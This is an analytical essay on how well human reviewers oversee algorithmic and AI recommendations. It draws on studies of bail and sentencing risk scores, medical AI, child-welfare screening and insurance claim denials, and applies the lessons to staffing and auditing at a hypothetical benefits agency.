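People who use a language model don't always copy its answers. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people worked on problems with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Their final answers didn't follow the pattern that copying would produce, and the paper attributes their gains to getting useful help from the model and checking it for errors. A caseworker who sees only a finished recommendation has less opportunity to do either.

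The most encouraging result for human review comes from a simulation of court work. Courts in Los Angeles receive up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which creditors usually win because the debtor never responds. Staff spend about four minutes checking each file against more than a dozen legal requirements. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that assesses whether each requirement is met and cites the relevant passage in the file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned some of them to use the assistant.

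Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. They accepted some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them. In 78% of cases, unaided students correctly judged whether the creditor had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time. The assistant alone was right in 87%, and students who used it in 88%. They were also slightly more accurate than the assistant on five of the other six requirements, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

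This is one of the few cases where a system was better than people and their review doesn't seem to have made its results worse. The task probably helped. Finding the date of the last payment in a file of about 55 pages takes time, but once the assistant has cited the page, a student can check the date in seconds. A caseworker reviewing a fraud score has nothing comparable to check. The students also had up to ten minutes per file, more than twice as long as court staff spend.

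GPT-4.1 was already an old model when the study appeared, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes. If an assistant were right about 99% of the requirements, students who corrected all its mistakes but also overturned 1% of its right answers would be barely more accurate than the assistant alone.

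## Results from courts, hospitals and child protection

Most participants in these experiments were laypeople or were doing a task researchers had set them. Judges, doctors and child protection workers have used automated advice on real cases, where a wrong decision can put someone in jail or leave a child in danger.

Most of the evidence comes from courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review it and conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges are free to ignore even an accurate score. An earlier analysis they cite pooled 22 studies and found that courts with risk tools incarcerated somewhat fewer people, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

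### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976. The 2011 scoring sheet added 7 points if the defendant already had a case pending and 2 for a history of drug or alcohol abuse. Judges saw only the resulting rating of low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law required them to consider this rating. It also recommended against money bail (a payment required for release before trial) for anyone rated low or moderate risk.

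The Intercept (2020) reports that a 2018 study by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found a rise of 13 percentage points in releases without money bail after the law took effect, but judges drifted back to their old habits, and more than half of the gain had disappeared by early 2016. The law did less to get people out of jail. The release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 points, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, but would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the recommendation.

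Before the law, judges released only 32% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, according to McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, and the law raised such decisions by about half. Part of the increase came from judges who had not looked at the risk scores until the law made them, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the recommendation. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate them because judges already had the scores before June 2011, while the recommendation was new and covered only scores up to 13. Albright compared defendants just below that cutoff with those just above it, before and after the law. After allowing for the judges who had newly begun to look at the scores, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cutoff.

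The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant. Albright suggests it still influenced them because, if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can blame the legislature. The results fit this explanation, but they cover only how judges set bail, not their motives or whether the extra releases were wise.

In a previous version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. The recommendation therefore widened a racial gap, even though its rule was the same for everyone.

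Kentucky also tried automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences, without a decision by a judge. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) found that total hours in detention fell by 43% and missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, with no clear change in new arrests. These were minor cases, so the result is weak evidence of how automatic release would work for more serious charges.

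### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

The first randomised trial of a risk score with real judges took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment, the bail tool mentioned earlier, for every case, but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases.

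| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released on a signed promise to return | 705 (75%) | 705 (74%) |
| Defendant missed a court date | 29% | 30% |
| Police arrested the defendant for a new crime | 28% | 27% |

The score had little overall effect. There were tentative signs that it made judges more lenient with women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky, but these could easily be due to chance.

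A second analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), also found no significant improvement in judges' decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that it found the tool's recommendations would have been worse than the judges' unaided decisions, because the tool recommended cash bail for more people who would not have reoffended. Judges who kept to their own views may therefore have been right.

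The trial covered one county, and the early analysis followed defendants for only a year. The same court handled both groups. A judge who saw the score in half of her cases might have started to weigh the facts it uses in the other half, which would hide some of the score's effect.

A larger trial in four Utah counties found a bigger change. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases, which judges decided from paper files without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. Judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they had no score from the tool and 23.6% when they had one. Even with the score, they overrode most recommendations to release. Among defendants whom the tool would have released, judges imposed cash bail on about 80% without seeing the score and 72% after seeing it.

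About 16% of defendants in the group without scores were arrested again within two years, compared with 17% of those with scores, a difference that could be due to chance. The score made judges somewhat more lenient without clearly increasing rearrests. The results may have differed from Wisconsin's because judges there already released three-quarters of defendants, so a tool that mostly recommends release had less to change. But the Utah tool couldn't score some people with records from other states, and few courts decide bail from documents alone.

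### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia began using risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. A low enough score produced a recommendation for "diversion" to another punishment. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges paid attention to the recommendation. Offenders who only just qualified for it were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who only just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

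Judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. Longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores, so the total number of people incarcerated stayed the same. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

One reason was a conflict over aims. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have traditionally been lenient with the young because they consider them less to blame. If judges had always followed the tool, young offenders' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders, but it actually rose by 4. Counting these overrides as mistakes would confuse a disagreement about punishment with a failure to predict reoffending.

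Average sentences for sex offenders fell, which nobody had planned. The state had let judges use a high score to justify a longer sentence but made no provision for shorter ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient from political attack, much as the recommendation did in Kentucky.

Stevenson and Doleac mainly compare offenders who were eligible for scoring with those who weren't, before and after the change. Anything else that affected only one of these groups in the same years could distort the result. In the later journal version (2024), they again found that the scores brought no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

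Judges may also use a score to defend a decision they would have made anyway. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that judges cited scores selectively to justify harsh conditions before trial. A judge who does this appears to be following the tool, so the rate of agreement overstates the tool's influence.

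### The judges who beat the algorithm

These studies estimate the average effect of giving judges a score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges individually to see whose overrides improved outcomes.

Their method would also work at the benefits agency. Suppose the agency assigns flagged claims to caseworkers at random, and two caseworkers each receive 1,000 claims and pay 500. If the agency had instead paid the 500 claims with the lowest scores from each group, 100 of those payments would have gone to fraudsters. The first caseworker pays 80 fraudsters, so her overrides improve on the system, while the second pays 130, so his overrides make the results worse. Both pay the same number of claims, so the difference isn't due to one being stricter.

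Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. They compared the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again with the share expected if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, they used similar defendants whose cases had gone to more lenient judges, much as Kleinberg and colleagues did in New York.

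Judges often overrode the algorithm, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm's. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of judges chose whom to override no better than chance.

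The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The two groups of judges had similar political affiliations and years of experience, though fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the weaker judges were also too suspicious of defendants with an address in another state, which predicts little.

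Weaker judges also overreacted when someone on release was arrested for a serious violent crime. After they heard such a case, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points. The better judges showed no such drop.

The study included only 62 judges, of whom about six beat the algorithm, so any account of what made them better is tentative. It also assumes that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law required. If some had other aims, as in Virginia, part of their apparent lack of skill may reflect a different view of what bail is for.

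Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain defendants. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so public pressure didn't make judges use the tool better.

### Radiologists and other doctors

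Unlike a bail judge, who may hear facts that no database holds, a radiologist often looks at the same image as the AI. In a 2023 experiment, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues asked professional radiologists to assess past patients' chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. According to a summary by Angelova and colleagues, the predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when they also had the clinical history.

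The radiologists made two mistakes when combining the AI's prediction with their own opinion. They gave the prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent evidence even though both were based on the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, it would usually be better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have them work on it together. The answers didn't affect any patient's treatment, so radiologists might behave differently in a clinic.

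The Swedish MASAI trial used software to choose whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Its earlier results showed that radiologists found more cancers this way, but did not show whether they missed fewer dangerous ones.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared women screened by radiologists using AI with women screened by ordinary double reading. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. Over the two years after screening, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group, according to HealthDay (2026). In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear, epocrates reports. Radiologists with AI caught about 80% of cancers,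 compared with about 74% for double reading.

The 12% fall in interval cancers that ecancer reports is less certain than it sounds, because it amounts to roughly 82 cancers instead of 93, with about 53,000 women in each group. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse than double reading, and they showed that it was no worse, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

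Radiologists using AI detected about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the difference may be tumours that the next screening would have caught in time, or that would never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help to show how many.

Language models have also begun to check clinicians' work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o read the clinician's notes during the visit and flagged possible errors. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant.

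In these clinics, the clinician formed a view first and the system then checked it for errors, a reversal of the usual roles. This removes the risk that an early recommendation will stop the clinician from thinking. However, the reviewers judged written records, so the system could have made care look better than it was by prompting clinicians to write fuller notes. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say that they felt better afterwards. OpenAI also helped run the study, so it would be valuable for researchers with no stake in the product to repeat it.

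### Call screeners and the faulty scores

The best field evidence that people can resist a wrong score comes from a mistake at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Call screeners there decide which reports a social worker should investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20, which estimates from public records how likely it is that the county will remove the children from their home or that someone will report the family again. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the screen shows "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the report.

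For a time, some of the scores were wrong because faulty database queries returned zero for certain facts about families, which often made the families look safer than they were. The county disclosed the problem, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% to investigators when the correct score was higher than the one shown, and around 30% when it wasn't. Investigators offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the first group, but to only 15% in the second. Screeners hadn't ignored the tool, since the share of the highest-risk reports they sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71% after it was introduced.

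The screeners had information that the tool lacked. They had heard the call, which might describe a child's injuries or a parent's drinking that week, and they could open the county's records, where the facts that the tool had read as zero were still correct. Most had learned the job before the tool existed, so they were used to reading these records. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a list of the tool's inputs might have exposed the fault, or persuaded screeners that they didn't need to check the records.

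Screeners were less successful when the score was too high. When a family had the "mandatory" label by mistake, they sent it to investigators 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all families with the label. That is a small difference if the goal is to spare families a needless investigation.

It is also unclear whether any screener noticed that a score was wrong. A screener who decided mainly from the call and the records would produce the same pattern without suspecting the tool. Many of the errors were small, and because the study looks back at past decisions, it can't isolate their causes. An investigator's offer of services is another official's judgment and doesn't prove that a child was in danger.

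### Why some people corrected the system

The Allegheny screeners and the better bail judges both had information that the system lacked, but it helped them in different ways. When the tool wrongly recorded no history for a family, a screener could see the family's long history with the county and correct the error. The judges were trying to correct a forecast, which is harder because even someone with every relevant fact can't know whether a defendant will come back to court. Most judges made the forecast worse when they tried to correct it.

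So extra information isn't enough for good oversight. In the mid-Atlantic city, weak and strong judges worked in the same courts and could see the same kinds of facts, but only a few used the ones that mattered. Utah's judges had little beyond the arresting officer's account and whatever criminal records they looked up, but still overrode most recommendations to release.

Time probably matters too. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners did well partly because they had time to inspect the records, whereas judges often decide bail in a few minutes. No study here varied how much time people had on the same cases, so the size of the effect is unknown. In MASAI, the software reduced the total amount of reading, but that doesn't show radiologists spent longer on the difficult scans.

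McKay points out that judges find out about a mistake only when a defendant they released disappears or commits a crime. They can draw the wrong lesson from that news, as did the judges who became harsher after hearing about one violent arrest. A yearly comparison of a judge's releases with those of colleagues who hear similar cases would be more useful, although it still couldn't show which individual decisions were wrong.

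People routinely overrode the systems in nearly all of these places, including those where overriding did harm. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval for some overrides, and screeners still rejected a third of the mandatory labels. People can't correct a system unless they feel free to disagree with it, but the Kentucky and mid-Atlantic judges did feel free, and when they disagreed they mostly set more bail or chose the wrong people to release.

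The benefits agency's caseworkers fall somewhere between the screeners and the judges. They can find out with a phone call whether the cleaner's employer reported her wages late, but whether she meant to deceive the agency is closer to the kind of question that most bail judges answered worse than the algorithm.

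## What reviewers need to do the job

The phone call to the employer helps the cleaner only if the caseworker can act on the answer (causal power), has enough information to know the call is worth making (epistemic access), is alert enough to make it (self-control), and wants to get the decision right (fitting intentions). *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives these as the four conditions of effective oversight.

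### Reviewers who lack one thing

A caseworker may have everything she needs except the power to change the result. She learns from the employer that the wages were late and clicks "pay", but the software requires a manager's approval, which the manager never gives. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, because she only seems able to change the result. A stop button that doesn't work is another example. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice saw less of a connection between themselves and the crash. They also felt they had known less about the situation. If caseworkers react the same way, taking away their power may also make them feel less informed about the files they sign.

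Suppose a caseworker has everything she needs to review claims except knowledge. She can pay any claim, but her screen shows only a score, the words "high risk" and two buttons. She has no payslips, and nobody has told her that half of the flags are wrong. She needs to know enough to recognise a doubtful refusal and what to do about it, but she doesn't need to know everything about the system.

A reviewer's self-control depends heavily on the job. A caseworker with full authority and a complete file may still be too tired to exercise it eleven hours into a shift. Boredom can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

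Finally, a caseworker who is rested, well informed and authorised to pay a claim may still not want to, perhaps because her bonus depends on how many claims she refuses. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) gives the example of the Robodebt staff, who had targets for debt notices. Good intentions can also conflict. A recruiter who has to hire the best candidates and also correct an unfair ranking may find that correcting it means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

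Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective reviewer is someone who is morally responsible and has the right intentions. Their argument defines the "moral crumple zone" more exactly, as a case where an organisation blames someone who lacked power, knowledge or self-control.

The definition is less useful for predicting which reviewers will do well. Most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges had the power to override the algorithm and probably meant well, but their decisions were worse than its recommendations. Almost any failure can be explained afterwards as a lack of knowledge, including this one, since the judges didn't know which facts to trust. Sterz and colleagues also don't say how much of each condition is enough. An agency still has to measure whether its reviewers are failing, and can then use the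 four conditions to find out why.

### From conditions to working arrangements

EDPS bases its advice on the same four conditions, and its May 2026 checklist for organisations includes much of that advice. The checklist gives no evidence for individual items, and some are better supported than others.

| Arrangement | What it protects | At the benefits agency | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload limit | Knowledge, self-control | No caseworker gets more files than she can read | Research on time pressure, though the number is a judgment |
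| Second independent reviewer | Knowledge | Two caseworkers assess a large refusal separately | Simulations using past judgments |
| Visible override control | Power | "Pay" is as easy to click as "refuse" | Judgment, supported by past failures |
| Protection from reprisal | Power, intentions | Managers can't mark staff down for justified overrides | Case histories |
| Planted errors | Self-control | Some files are inventions with known answers | Laboratory experiments and airport practice |
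| Periodic work without the system | Knowledge | Caseworkers decide some files without a flag or score | Judgment, prompted by one study of doctors |

A second reviewer helps most when she makes different mistakes from the first. If two caseworkers each miss half of the wrong flags, and their mistakes are unrelated, only a quarter will get past both. If both accept a refusal because they saw the same "high risk" label, the second adds almost nothing. EDPS describes two versions of this check. The second person can review the first person's decision, or both can decide without knowing what the other thinks. Deciding separately protects better against a shared mistake. The best support for it is the simulation by Berger and colleagues, in which a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer settled disagreements, although none of the data came from a benefits office.

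The evidence for protecting staff from reprisal comes mainly from places that failed to protect them. In the Polish jobseeker system, the managers who discouraged overrides feared scrutiny from their own superiors. People will clearly override less when their boss forbids it, but a written promise of protection may not be enough to reassure them. Paperwork can also discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues warn that a reviewer who must file a report only when she overrides the system may accept outputs that she would otherwise reject. The agency could avoid this by asking for a one-line reason for every decision, including refusals that follow the system's recommendation.

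### Time to read the file

The best-known dispute about review time concerns Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's software checked the diagnosis on certain claims against a list of conditions for which the company considered the test or treatment necessary. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor for rejection. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit fifty rejections, and former employees said the doctors never saw the patients' records.

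One of the patients, himself a physician, got a $350 bill for a vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside doctor read the file and overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal such a rejection. It sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases each had handled.

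Cigna replied that the process covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, checked claims only after treatment, and automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked. It said the software only matched codes, without algorithms or AI, and that the patient's doctor could resubmit a claim with a corrected code. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information.

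The 94% figure doesn't show how carefully doctors examined the other 6%, and a hand-written list can refuse people just as automatically as a machine-learning model. Cigna's better argument is that matching codes is a simple task that seldom needs a doctor. If that is right, Cigna could have let the software refuse these claims openly and made corrections easy. But the patients who sued say their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was necessary.

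State insurance commissioners and federal lawmakers asked Cigna for more information (Becker's, *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*), and patients filed a class action in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed some of their claims and let others continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, quotes the judge's objection to letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which he found contrary to the plan's wording. But the judge was ruling only on whether the case could go ahead, not on how the doctors had worked. In August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed]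 Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

Caseworkers at the invented agency review forty files in an eight-hour day, which leaves 12 minutes per file, far more than 1.2 seconds. That may be plenty for a simple file and far too little for one that needs a phone call. Suppose the agency times careful reviews and finds that reading a file takes 15 minutes and that a third of files need another 30 minutes of calls. The average is then 25 minutes, so a caseworker can properly review about 19 files a day, and the agency needs roughly twice the staff. The EDPS also recommends that reviewers have no other tasks during this work and get a break after emotionally demanding decisions.

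More time won't help much if reviewers don't know what to look for. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier when they focused on borderline grades or on mistakes they had learned to expect from the AI. The four workshops were small and explored how the work felt, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors. Still, the agency could easily tell its caseworkers that late wage reports cause many of the wrong flags.

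### Skills that fade

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation weakens the skills people need to correct it. An operator who once ran a plant by hand and now watches a computer run it gets less practice. But she has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the job requires the most skill. The first operators of an automated plant can still draw on what they learned before automation, but their successors may never learn those skills.

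Bainbridge also noticed a problem that practice can't solve. As EDPS recounts, a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. The operator can't check every step as fast as the computer takes it, so at best they can judge whether the results look acceptable.

Direct evidence of lost skill among doctors is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that had tested for it. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.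 According to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a higher share lowers patients' risk of later bowel cancer and death.

| | Before the software | After the software |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later procedures, 39 more than they did. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

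But nobody assigned patients at random to the two periods. Patients examined without the software after it became available may have differed from earlier ones, and the season or some other change could also have affected the results. The study followed 19 experienced doctors in one country. Even if the software did cause the drop, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, a habit that might be easier to reverse.

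Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them practice on a simulator. The EDPS similarly recommends testing reviewers periodically without the system's help. Whether such sessions preserve skill is still largely a matter of judgment, but they also let an agency measure how accurate its reviewers are on their own. If caseworkers decide 20 files a month without a flag or score, the agency can use the results to help judge whether the system improves their decisions.

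### What the reviewer sees, and when

Seeing a score first can shape how a caseworker reads the rest of the case. Sterz and colleagues compare the score to an anchor because a judge who has seen a high risk score pays more attention to facts that fit it. An agency could hide the score until the caseworker has recorded her own view.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos studied 199 people who were choosing ways to cut the carbohydrates in a meal with an AI's help. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. They also tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so managers should expect complaints.

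One drawback of deciding first is that people defend an answer once they have given it. In the data from Berger and colleagues, everyone who stubbornly rejected good advice had answered before seeing it. This is a reason to send disagreements to a colleague instead of asking the caseworker to review her own decision.

Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though knowing why the system flagged a claim should help a reviewer spot a bad reason. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easy-to-understand explanation.

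Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations do help under some conditions. In their experiments, people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced blind reliance on the AI when the maze was hard, the explanation made its answer easy to check, and a correct answer earned more money. This fits the Los Angeles court simulation, where law students could check the passages the assistant cited. A caseworker who reads "High risk because of employment pattern" has nothing to check, but if she reads "Declared £640 for March, tax record shows £0", she knows to open the March payslip.

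Another design, for questions with many possible answers, is to show the reviewer a short list that contains the right one with, say, 95% probability, and let them choose only from that list. Sterz and colleagues report that this has made joint decisions more accurate on certain tasks. A short list wouldn't help with a choice between paying and refusing, but it could help a caseworker identify why two income records disagree.

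Telling reviewers how their decisions turned out may help them learn when to trust a system, but it can also make them trust it too little. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a person. The agency might do better to tell caseworkers how often each type of flag proved correct over a year than to circulate the system's most absurd errors.

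### Planted errors

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Airports test their screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage at unpredictable moments. The screener has to respond and immediately learns whether she was right. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends something similar for automated decisions, provided the test doesn't affect real people or disrupt the reviewers' work. An agency could mix invented claims into a caseworker's queue and remove them before any letter goes out.

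Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. They also found that frequency mainly changes how willing people are to report a target. When targets are common, people miss fewer but raise more false alarms. Planted errors may therefore make caseworkers overturn more outputs, including correct ones, so the agency should also plant claims that the system has judged correctly.

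The method suits the agency's checks of low-scoring claims better than its reviews of flagged claims. Half of the flags are wrong, so caseworkers who review them already see plenty of errors. The people who check a random sample of low-scoring claims find fraud in only 2.6% of them, so their attention is much more likely to drift. The experiments used pictures, though, and reading a benefits file is slower and more deliberate.

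### Measuring the quality of review

An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this rate as a warning sign, but notes that it may also reflect trust in the tool.

An override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose two teams at the agency each review 200 flagged claims, 100 honest and 100 fraudulent.

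| | Honest claimants cleared | Fraudulent claims cleared | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 55 | 5 | 30% | 50 |
| Team B | 30 | 30 | 30% | 100 |

Without review, the system would have made 100 wrong decisions. Team A halves that number, and Team B does no better than if it had picked its overrides at random. A manager who saw only the override rate would think the teams were equally good, and a manager who set a target for it would get overrides but not necessarily better decisions.

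The agency should therefore measure the two shares used earlier, the wrong outputs that reviewers overturn (*h*) and the right outputs that they overturn (*f*). EDPS suggests tracking how many errors reviewers detect and how often they override. Those two figures are enough to calculate *f* if the agency also knows the share of outputs that are right (*a*):

*f* = (override rate − (1 − *a*)*h*)/*a*

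For Team A this gives (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.55)/0.5, or 5%. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight that only detects errors from synergy, a more demanding goal in which people also leave good outputs unchanged, and the person and system together do better than either would alone. A high *h* is enough for detecting errors, but synergy also requires a low *f*.

Checking reviewers' decisions requires knowing the right answers. Planted claims are an easy way to provide them, but reviewers may learn to recognise the fake ones. A better check is to have investigators reopen a random sample of real files, including refusals where the caseworker agreed with the system, without telling the investigators what the system or the caseworker decided.

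The samples also have to be large enough. If a team clears 55 of 100 honest claimants in a test, its true rate is probably between 45% and 65%. With only 20 such claims, the range is roughly 33% to 77%, so a caseworker could look careless one month and excellent the next without changing how she works.

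## What happens to review as decisions multiply

A caseworker who spends 12 minutes on each file reviews five files an hour. If she has 1,500 hours a year left for reviews after holidays, training and meetings, she can review 7,500 files. The agency would need about 133 caseworkers to review all 1,000,000 claims, and about 13 to review a tenth of them.

### What each extra reviewer achieves

In the earlier example, caseworkers overturn 50% of the system's wrong outputs and 2% of its right ones. If they review every claim, the agency's errors fall from 100,000 to 68,000.

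Now suppose the caseworkers review only a tenth of the claims, selected by an agency referral rule that picks out 40% of the errors. Those 100,000 claims include 40,000 wrong outputs and 60,000 right ones. The caseworkers correct 20,000 of the wrong outputs and wrongly change 1,200 of the right ones, so the agency is left with 100,000 − 20,000 + 1,200 = 81,200 errors.

| Claims reviewed | Caseworkers | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors left |
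|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| A random tenth | 13 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 96,800 |
| A tenth with 40% of the errors | 13 | 20,000 | 1,200 | 81,200 |
| The 120,000 flagged claims, with 60% of the errors | 16 | 30,000 | 1,200 | 71,200 |
| All | 133 | 50,000 | 18,000 | 68,000 |

Thirteen caseworkers review the tenth of claims that contains 40% of the errors, and they remove 18,800 errors, or about 1,400 each. Reviewing the other 900,000 claims takes 120 more people, who remove another 13,200 errors, or about 110 each. At £10 a review, removing each of those 13,200 errors costs about £680. Choosing claims well matters more than hiring, because 16 caseworkers who review the flagged claims do almost as well as 133 who review everything.

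If caseworkers overturn more than about 3.6% of correct outputs, the extra reviews introduce more errors among those 900,000 claims than they fix. Haste can also make full review less accurate than selective review. If hurried caseworkers catch only 25% of wrong outputs, full review leaves 93,000 errors, while review of the well-chosen tenth leaves 91,200.

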